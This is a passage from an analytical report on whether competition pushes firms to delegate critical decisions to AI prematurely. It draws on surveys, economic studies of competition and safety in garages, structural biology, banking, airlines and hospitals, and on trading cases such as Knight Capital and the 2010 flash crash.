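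The two samples, each made up of different, self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, are only loosely comparable. About 118 of August's 140 respondents worked for firms with agents, so chance alone could move the 56% by about 9 points either way. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample and 44% of July's. Their larger share in August cannot explain the fall, because they were more willing than average to drop review, and their own figure fell from 88% to 61%. But the share of respondents using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Few technologies spread that fast, which suggests that the August respondents came from rather different firms.

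The July figure may also have been unusually high. An earlier VentureBeat report, which Machine Learning Times (2026) summarized, put the share at two thirds across 157 enterprises. The comparable August figure is 47% if that share included firms without agents and 56% if it did not, so the share fell by between 10 and 19 points.

If the fall is real, it counts against the view that firms have no choice, because rivals' use of agents is very unlikely to have become less threatening in a month. Firms also had a reason for caution. Among August respondents whose firms test AI before release, 61% said that something had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. However, the figures do not show why firms changed their minds, and many were giving up a plan rather than a working system. Of firms with agents, only 32% were already allowing unreviewed changes in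 August, and only for low-risk agents or changes.

### Whether waiting has cost firms anything

Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI, thinks that large companies are adopting it too slowly. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, he blames a shortage of skilled people, caution and executives protecting themselves, and warns that their competitors "won't wait". He cites a survey in which 65% of public company directors ranked AI as the top issue on their boards' agendas. This is good evidence that boards are paying attention to AI, but they can discuss it without asking anyone to remove human review. Ford, whose experience he recounts, lost time and money by relying on AI quality checks too early, before it rehired experienced engineers.

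There seems to be no well-documented case of a firm that failed because it kept people in charge of a critical decision for too long. A company whose product AI has made obsolete is not an example, because automating its own decisions sooner might not have saved it. Failures caused by waiting would be harder to identify than failures caused by bad automation, so the lack of examples does not prove that waiting is safe.

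The survey by Yotzov and colleagues gives a rough idea of what is at stake for a typical firm. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years, so a firm that held back during that time probably gave up little. Executives expected more from the next three years, but the average gain they predicted was only 1.4% in productivity and 0.8% in output. The earlier example of selection assumed that delegating firms grow 10% faster every period. An advantage of 0.8% over three years would be far too small to offset even a 2% yearly chance of ruin.

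These averages include many firms that barely use AI, and they would hide a large gain at any one firm. They also compare each firm with its own past rather than with its rivals. If one lender has halved its costs, its competitors are under pressure whatever the average across four countries.

Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different things. If a hospital copies a famous hospital 1,000 miles away, the two are not competing for patients, so the reason is probably information or reputation. If pressure from investors is the cause, listed companies should delegate sooner than similar private ones. If pressure from customers is the cause, firms that delegate late should lose business to those that delegated early, especially where customers can easily switch. Large firms have higher adoption rates, but that could be because they have more rivals watching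 them or because they have more money and more work to automate. A rise in share price after an AI announcement would show that investors welcomed the news, but they could be wrong about its value to the firm.

### What information could change

In an information cascade, publishing the results of failed pilots may be enough to stop firms from adopting a bad system. Accurate adoption statistics could help the transport firm that thought everyone was using AI. This information would matter much less to the executive who already expects automation to fail but follows her rivals to protect her job. Her board would have to stop punishing managers for mistakes that their rivals didn't also make. Where investors' mistaken expectations drive adoption, the investors need the information, but the firm may be reluctant to publish results that would lower its share price.

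A firm that really would lose customers by waiting needs either a rule or agreement that makes its rivals wait too, or customers who value reliability enough to stay.

A mistaken belief about how many rivals have automated can also become true. Suppose a lender loses $100,000 a year for every tenth of its rivals that automate. Automating too early would cost it $300,000 a year in bad loans, net of any savings, so waiting costs less as long as fewer than 30% of its rivals have automated. If 16% have done so but the lender believes 60% have, it expects waiting to cost $600,000 instead of $160,000, and it automates. Publishing the true figure beforehand would prevent this. But if enough lenders act on the same mistake first, the true figure passes 30% and waiting becomes more expensive than automating. This is similar to the case in which two firms may both wait or both deploy early, depending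 on what each expects the other to do.

Firms may be slower to withdraw from AI than they were to adopt it, even after the belief that led them to adopt it has gone. Yue (2011), in *Asymmetric Effects of Fashions on the Formation and Dissolution of Networks*, studied the board ties that large American companies formed with internet companies between 1996 and 2006. Fashion had more influence on whether companies formed these ties than on whether they ended them, and the ties often outlasted the fashion. Yue attributes this to partners getting to know each other directly and then relying less on what others think. Direct experience of an AI system could similarly help a firm judge it better than its rivals' enthusiasm did, if the firm can see the system's errors.

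## What competition did to safety in other industries

There is little direct evidence on whether competition makes firms hand critical decisions to AI too early, but economists have studied how competition affects quality and safety in several older industries. The best studies compare people or firms that did the same work under different amounts of competition. Comparing markets with many competitors to markets with few could mislead, because they also differ in other ways. For example, a city garage has more rivals than a rural one, but it also services different cars.

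### Garages that passed dirty cars

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at licensed private garages. When economists studied the system, the state set the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed. This saved drivers a repair bill and made them more likely to come back for other work.

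Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After accounting for the neighborhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led a station to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect. Over the four years, competition added at least 39,000 passes.

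The pattern of passes suggests cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car has completed its self-checks. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so erasing codes was easier to get away with on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Honest differences between neighborhoods are less likely to produce that gap, although the comparison covered all older and newer cars, not just those built near the 2000 cutoff.

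Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell by about 0.8 points for each additional nearby station. Competition for customers cannot explain that fall, so crowded areas probably differ in ways the researchers could not measure. They accept that their results do not definitively show cause and effect.

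New stations had the most to gain from leniency, since about three quarters of them closed within two years. Each extra rival raised their pass rates by 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established stations. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations led the decline in standards. But with no rivals, a new station's pass rate was about one percentage point lower than an established station's. By these estimates, new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and the average station had 1.6.

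Drivers could see how well garages tested their cars' emissions, and they rewarded the garages that did it badly, because other people breathed the pollution. A loan applicant likewise usually wants an approval more than an accurate assessment, so competition for applicants could reward a lender whose AI system approves too many loans, at least until the loans go bad.

Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were in a laboratory test and run differently on the road. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a statistical study that found more cheating where competition between carmakers was fiercer.

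### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. A team that keeps working can improve its result, but another team may publish first. A firm deciding how long to test an AI system faces much the same choice, which makes structural biology the closest parallel to early deployment.

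Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied about 20,000 proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it, and compared proteins near the top of this ranking with proteins near the bottom. Those near the top were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. University and company scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality scores were 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

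Important proteins might be harder to solve. Allowing for size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, but these measures do not capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used publicly funded consortia as a comparison group. Scientists in the consortia had much less reason to race, because they aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more important, but less steeply. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition shortened work on the important proteins by about four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

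The consortia are an imperfect comparison because they tended to choose simpler proteins. They finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often skipped writing a paper, and their work was still of at least equal quality. Working faster doesn't have to lower quality if the time is saved on something other than the experiment or the checks.

Hill and Stein avoided the problem of harder proteins by running a randomized survey. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, telling some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that this was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest, but scored only 3.4% lower on the researchers' index of planned quality checks. The survey recorded what 309 people, about a tenth of those invited, thought they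 would do. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly.

Scientists may also overestimate how much competition they face. Those surveyed put the chance of a competing team at 57% for a project likely to appear in a mid-ranking journal and 72% for one likely to appear in a top journal. In the archive, only about 8% of structures from university and company scientists involved a race. The archive misses teams that gave up early, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. This possible overestimate resembles the mistaken belief among British businesses that nearly everyone else was already using AI.

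*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though winners received more attention. A first-mover advantage may therefore cause rushing even if the first mover wins much less than the whole market.

The lost quality mattered more for some uses than for others. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug requires a precise one. About 35% of the structures from university and company scientists did not meet a proposed resolution standard for drug design.

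Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement appeared after an average of 3.1 years and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They reach the upper figure by attributing every repeated structure to racing, although scientists may repeat an experiment for other reasons.

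### Banks and airlines with less to lose

For much of the twentieth century, regulation protected American banks from competition. A bank's license, or charter, was valuable because it gave the owners years of future profits, which they would lose if the bank failed. But federal deposit insurance gave owners a reason to take risks, because the premium did not depend on how much risk the bank took, and owners kept the gains while the insurer covered most of the losses.

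Suppose a bank with $4 million of its owners' capital can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million. The bet loses $1 million on average. But if it fails, the owners lose only their $4 million and the insurer pays the other $8 million, so the owners expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = $3 million. If they would also lose a charter worth $8 million, failure costs them $12 million and they refuse the bet. If competition reduces the charter's value to $2 million, failure costs them $6 million, and they expect to gain $2 million by taking the bet.

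Deposit insurance worked well for decades, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose by taking risks. In data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that lenders considered them safer.

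The evidence is weaker than in the garage or protein studies because a well-run bank may have both a valuable charter and a low risk of failure, whatever its rivals do. High interest rates and recession also hurt banks in the early 1980s. Some later studies likewise found that banks with more to lose took less risk, but the results overall were mixed. One reason to expect exceptions is that managers who would lose their jobs if the bank failed may be more cautious than its owners would like. Another is that competition can reduce the interest that borrowers pay, which makes them less likely to default.

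In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose used data from 1957 to 1986 on 35 large American passenger airlines and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among smaller carriers. An airline short of money might postpone maintenance or cut training, and passengers would have trouble noticing before an accident.

Rose's study concerns profits, however, and competition is only one reason profits fall. Higher fuel prices and recessions also reduce them, and bad management may reduce both profits and safety. Accidents are also so rare that chance strongly affects any one airline's record. After the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, competition increased but the industry's accident rate continued its long decline. Better aircraft and safety rules that applied to every carrier may have outweighed any pressure to cut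 corners.

### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the local health authorities and family doctors who bought care for patients. *Competition and Quality* (Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals with many potential rivals and hospitals with few, before and after competition began. Where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times fell but more heart attack patients died. Buyers could see waiting times but had little information about death rates, so hospitals seem to have shortened waits by letting the quality of care fall.

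In 2006, the government gave patients a choice of hospitals for planned treatment. The reforms also replaced negotiated prices with fixed ones, according to *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. This time competition appeared to save lives. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), by Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, found that heart attack deaths fell faster after the reforms in areas with more competition.

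O'Dowd (2011), in *Competition in healthcare can help to save lives, study concludes*, reported that competition cut heart attack deaths by 7% over three years, saving about 900 lives. The study covered more than 430,000 patients between 2002 and 2008. If the patients were spread evenly over those years, competition saved about one life for every 200 patients in the three-year period.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, also compared changes in more and less competitive areas, and linked stronger competition to fewer deaths and shorter hospital stays at no extra cost. Their agreement with Cooper and colleagues is reassuring, but both teams studied the same reform in the same country, so anything else that changed in competitive areas around 2006 could have skewed both results.

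People having a heart attack do not usually choose their hospital, yet researchers use heart attack deaths to study the effects of hospital competition. Mordoh (2011) explains that these deaths are fairly common and hard to hide, and that hospitals have less chance to pick healthier patients in an emergency. But the reform would have had to improve heart attack care indirectly, perhaps because hospitals competing for planned operations became better managed in general. If new heart treatments happened to reach city hospitals first, the studies could have mistaken their effect for that of competition. O'Dowd reported that health policy experts questioned Cooper and colleagues' interpretation.

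### What the cases have in common

| Case | Price | What customers could easily see | Who bore most of the harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Fixed | Whether the car passed | People breathing the air | More rivals, more false passes |
| Protein structures | None | Who published first | Later researchers | Racing lowered quality |
| Banks | Partly regulated | Little about risk | The deposit insurer | Less valuable charters, more risk |
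| Airlines | Regulated until 1978 | Fares and schedules | Passengers and crew | Lower profits, more accidents |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Negotiated | Waiting times | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Fixed | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Patients | Fewer deaths |

When prices are fixed, firms compete by offering more of whatever else attracts customers. That may be safety, as the hospital studies suggest, or a false pass, as at New York's garages, so fixed prices alone do not make competition safe. For competition to improve safety, the price must also exceed the cost of serving one more customer, because a hospital that loses money on every extra patient has little reason to attract more.

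Visible quality protects people when they would suffer from a bad product and can turn it down in time, but visibility alone is not enough. Drivers saw quality and wanted less of it. Other biologists could check a structure's score once it was in the archive, but the first team still received more credit. Airlines only partly meet these conditions, because passengers have good reason to want safety but rarely see it before they buy.

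Only the protein study clearly shows a reward for being first, but its evidence is unusually good because scientists with less reason to race did better work on the same kinds of protein. The idea that firms take more risks when they have less to lose fits the banks and the smaller airlines. It fits the new garages only partly, because in quiet areas they were stricter than established ones.

The number of rivals alone is a poor predictor of misconduct. Thanassoulis's theoretical model in *Competition and Misconduct* (2023) shows that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. For example, a firm's managers might refuse to endanger a patient they can picture but tolerate a small rise in an error rate.

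Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways. Researchers also study industries with unusually good records, and striking results attract more attention. The safest conclusion is that competition improves whatever wins business, so it improves safety only if customers, insurers or regulators make safety worth paying for.

### What does not carry over to AI

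The garages and biologists mostly knew when they were cutting corners, but a manager who installs an unreliable AI system may not. Heavier penalties for cheating would therefore deter a garage more than they would deter such a manager.

Most of these studies measured small changes in how people did familiar work. The effect of another garage opening nearby on emissions testing is weak evidence of what happens when a hospital stops asking doctors to approve each dose. Delegation can also improve quality if the AI system makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces, whereas falsely passing a car on an emissions test does not make the car cleaner.

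Cheating at one garage does not mean its neighbor cheats, but lenders that use the same AI model all have its faults. Banks that have made similar loans are a closer parallel, since many can fail together. However, a developer may be able to correct a model's fault for every customer in a single update, while correcting each poor protein structure usually took a new experiment.

The researchers could do this work because New York recorded every emissions test and the Protein Data Bank scored every structure by the same standards. To repeat the garage study for AI lending, economists would need to know which decisions each lender handed to AI, when it stopped human review and how many rivals it faced. They would also need to know how often the decisions were wrong, which is especially hard to measure for refused loans.

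## Algorithmic trading, where speed decides who profits

Stock exchanges time-stamp every order, so trading has the detailed records that research on AI lending lacks. As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions. Trading in shares, currencies and most other major markets is now almost entirely electronic, and software places many orders that no person looks at individually. Much of that software is not AI because it follows rules that programmers wrote, but firms that use it still delegate decisions that can ruin them.

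### Why nobody can approve each order

A market maker is a firm that posts prices, called quotes, at which it will buy and sell a share. It might offer to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, and it earns the difference, or spread, when investors trade at both prices. If news raises the share's value to $100.10, the offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date, or stale. Anyone who buys before the market maker cancels that offer gains 9 cents a share at the firm's expense, a practice traders call sniping.

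Sniping often requires only speed and no judgment. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour or a day but are almost unrelated over a thousandth of a second, because the two trade in separate markets and one price always moves first. Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand chances a day to profit from the gap, worth roughly $75 million a year.

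The typical chance to profit lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A blink takes about 400 milliseconds, so a person who had to approve each order would have been too late even in 2005. The profit per unit traded hardly changed over those years. Competition just raised the speed needed to collect it, much as the Red Queen theory would predict.

### A race that investors pay for

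Exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. In Budish and colleagues' model, everyone sees the news at the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its stale quote, and the other fast firms send messages to snipe it. If *N* equally fast firms take part, including the market maker, the probability that another firm's message arrives before the market maker's is (*N* − 1)/*N*. With nine firms, the market maker loses eight races out of nine on average.

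The spread has to cover these losses. Suppose that investors arrive at a rate *i*, that the share's value jumps by an amount *J* at a rate *j*, and that the spread is *s*. In equilibrium,

*i* · *s*/2 = *j* · (*J* − *s*/2).

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what snipers stand to gain. If nine investors a minute each trade one share, and the share's value jumps by 10 cents once a minute, then half the spread is 1 cent. Investors pay a total of 9 cents a minute, which is also what the fastest sniper stands to gain.

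Firms keep joining until the prize just covers the cost of being fast. If the prize is 9 cents a minute and fast equipment costs each firm 1 cent a minute, nine firms join, spend 9 cents between them and make no profit. If none of them bought the equipment, each would still win an equal share of the races by luck and would save 1 cent a minute. But a single firm that then bought it would win every race, earning 9 cents a minute and spending only 1. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles the race to the bottom in Choi and colleagues' model, except that firms compete on speed instead of early deployment.

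Firms have spent heavily on small gains in speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that anyone trading in both markets had to use it "or they're dead", but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

A later extension of the model suggests that the observer exaggerated. In it, a slow firm can post quotes at the same spread as the fast ones, lose every race and still break even. In the example above, it would collect 9 cents a minute from investors and lose 9 cents to snipers. The model therefore shows that a slow firm cannot profit from the race, and that one whose quotes go stale more often than its rivals' will lose money, but it doesn't show that every firm must join the race.

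### What the races are worth

Most exchange data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of about 350 large companies, over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included attempts to trade or cancel that came too late. The paper counted a race when several traders acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

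| What Aquilina and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in a typical FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common lead of the winner over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |
| Yearly value of races in shares worldwide | About $5 billion (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) |

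A lead of 10 millionths of a second is one forty-thousandth of a blink. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, because the exchange's computers add small random delays.

Races cost any one investor little, adding about 0.005% to the cost of a trade, or 50 pence on £10,000. But ending them would reduce what investors pay in spreads by about 17%. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from British data and covers only shares, not currencies, bonds or futures. Firms outside the top six supplied about 58% of the quotes taken in races, so slower firms do survive, though most of them presumably use software too.

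These measurements cover speed and profit, not errors. Budish and colleagues suggest that speed and errors are linked because checking for errors takes time, which gives firms a reason to run less robust code if it is faster. This is plausible when a few millionths of a second decide who wins. But they make this argument outside their model, and they did not measure how many checks firms had dropped.

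### Auctions that would remove the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. Being first within the interval would bring no advantage. A firm that is faster by a time δ could gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last δ of the interval, too late for slower firms to react. With an interval of length τ, its advantage would be worth δ/τ of what it was before. For a lead of 10 millionths of a second and an interval of a tenth of a second, that is one ten-thousandth.

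Even in that final moment, several fast firms might want the same stale quote. They would then have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids would push the price toward the share's new value, leaving little profit for any of them.

These auctions would give software time to check its own orders without losing a race, but a tenth of a second is still too short to restore human review of each order.

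Exchanges have had little reason to adopt frequent batch auctions. In a 2023 talk, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish said that American exchanges charge only about $0.0001 per share on each side of a trade but earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and other speed technology. He and two colleagues modeled what would happen if one exchange switched to auctions. It would win business at first, but its competitors could copy it, and then none of them would earn anything from speed. Exchanges may therefore all prefer the present system. Budish thinks a push from regulators might be enough to change this, because the first exchange to switch would attract traders.

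A similar design, the periodic auction, has spread in Europe. These short auctions, held during the day, made up 7.9% of European share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026). Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) reports that in May they accounted for 10.6% of trading on exchanges, compared with 50.1% for continuous order books. Cboe is the largest operator of these auctions, so it has an interest in their success.

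These periodic auctions differ somewhat from the proposal by Budish and colleagues, which would run auctions on a fixed clock. Traders trigger the existing ones, Markets Media reported, and Cboe's *Periodic Auctions Book* varies their length at random and gives large orders priority over early ones. This reduces the reward for speed, but Cboe mainly advertises the auctions as a way to trade large amounts without moving the price. The EU's markets regulator also asked whether traders were using such auctions to get around its limits on trading hidden from public view. The auctions' growth is therefore weak evidence that traders want to end the race for speed, which can continue in the remaining order books.

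### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in under an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the failure in its settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

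On July 3, 2012, the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. To take part, Knight wrote new code for the software that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, but did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

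Knight began installing the new code on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

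Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect that an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. By the end, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

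When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit was also not connected to the software that sent the orders. An automatic cutoff at $2 million would have stopped the trading within about a second, at that morning's average pace. The engineers tried to find the fault while the system was running, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

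Knight's software was hand-written and involved no AI. Its fault was repeatable, and the SEC noted that a test in 2005 could have found it. A system that learns from data can also fail on inputs that nobody thought to test, which makes automatic limits on its actions even more important. Knight's staff had the authority to stop the trading but lacked the time and information to do so before the losses became enormous, so their monitoring did not amount to human review.

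### Whether competition caused the failure

Competition may be partly to blame. Knight had only 29 days between the program's approval and its launch. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that the New York Stock Exchange created the program to win back trading from Knight and others, and that Knight seemed to have timed its update to the launch. The exchange had already made 35 changes to its trading rules that year, and its rival Nasdaq had made 93. Christopher Nagy, who advised firms on their trading systems, told Gandel that the changes had to slow down "to give people time to test".

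However, the exchange had published the program's details the previous October, and Knight was among the firms that had tested it successfully. Knight's rivals faced the same timetable and do not appear to have had similar trouble. A short deadline might have hurried a technician in July 2012, but it doesn't explain why Knight had left unused code on its servers since 2003.

The SEC attributed the loss to missing controls. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it, no automatic firm-wide limit and no written procedure for installing this code. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it left test data running in another system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders.

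The SEC's order contains no evidence that years of competition discouraged Knight from spending enough on controls, though they might have. The SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken a rule, not why it had spent too little, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Rivals under the same pressure avoided such a failure, so competition was clearly not enough on its own to cause it.

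The case also counts against the view that firms are careful when they bear the losses from their own errors. Knight's loss was large enough to threaten its survival, and by July 2013 its parent company had merged with another trading firm. The prospect of such a loss had not made Knight careful, apparently because its managers did not know the danger existed. In the March before the loss, the chief executive had signed a document that he believed certified that the firm's controls met the SEC's requirements.

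### The flash crash of 2010

Knight bore most of the loss from its error, which also gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones. The harm spread much further on May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

The official report, published that September by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, traced the crash to a large order on a day when markets were already falling. An investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another.

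This reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program's sales would rise from 900 a minute to 4,500, even with no new buyers. During one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The fall spread from futures to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, and the exchanges later canceled them. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic five-second halt in the Chicago market.

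*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual futures trades from the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. So the crash did not require these firms' software to malfunction. Programs that had worked well in ordinary markets interacted badly in an unusual one, and a firm that tested only its own program would probably have missed the danger. The crash is therefore better evidence about how delegated decisions interact than about whether competition made any one firm delegate too early.

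### Limits that apply to every broker

In November 2010, six months after the crash, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop an order from reaching an exchange if it is mistaken, duplicates another order, or exceeds a preset credit or capital limit. A broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

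A rule of this kind can help with the race for speed. A broker that added checks on its own might send orders more slowly than its rivals, but if every broker has to run them, none can gain an advantage by skipping them. Brokers can still compete to make the checks faster.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls complied. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the software behind them malfunctioned. A firm can therefore complete the required steps and still miss the danger the rule is meant to address.

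Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it can't have added much incentive to be careful, and the limits the rule requires matter more than its fines.

There seems to be no published study that isolates the rule's effect on trading accidents. Such a study would be difficult because the rule applied to all brokers at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Exchanges also introduced new trading halts in the same years, and failures as large as Knight's are too rare for a before-and-after count to show much.

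### What AI decides in trading in 2026

Language models are far too slow for races that end within millionths of a second, so firms would use them for slower decisions, such as which shares to buy or how to respond to a company's announcement. A person could still review many of these decisions before the order goes out.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, provides the best recent figures on delegating decisions to AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms that completed the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, with conditional autonomy at 22%, and with broad autonomy at only 2%.

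Fewer than one in ten firms expected to let AI agents execute trades within the next year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2% of them is about two firms, and all described their own practices.

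These figures are evidence against the claim that competition leaves firms no choice but to hand decisions to AI. Trading firms gave up human review of individual orders when speed required it, but most still keep people in charge of decisions that AI could now make. Firms may be cautious, or AI agents may not yet trade profitably enough to be worth the risk. If profitability is the reason, firms could delegate quickly once the agents improve.

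Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does, and raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech that agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

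### Whether shared models will trade alike

Firms that keep control of their trades may still depend on the same suppliers. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). 凤凰网 reports that three suppliers account for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

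Central bankers worry that AI agents built on similar models will all buy or sell at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the example of traders using a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could make deposits and investments move faster even if each agent worked as intended. The flash crash is a precedent, although it involved much simpler programs.

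Trading firms may make similar trades even if they use AI models from different developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied in price trends, volatility, analysts' views and how far the price was from the asset's underlying value. The more capable two models were, the more alike they tended to be in trades that did not correct a wrong price. Whether they came from the same provider made no statistically significant difference, but seven models form only 21 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. It also used set scenarios, whereas a firm would give its agents its own data, instructions and limits.

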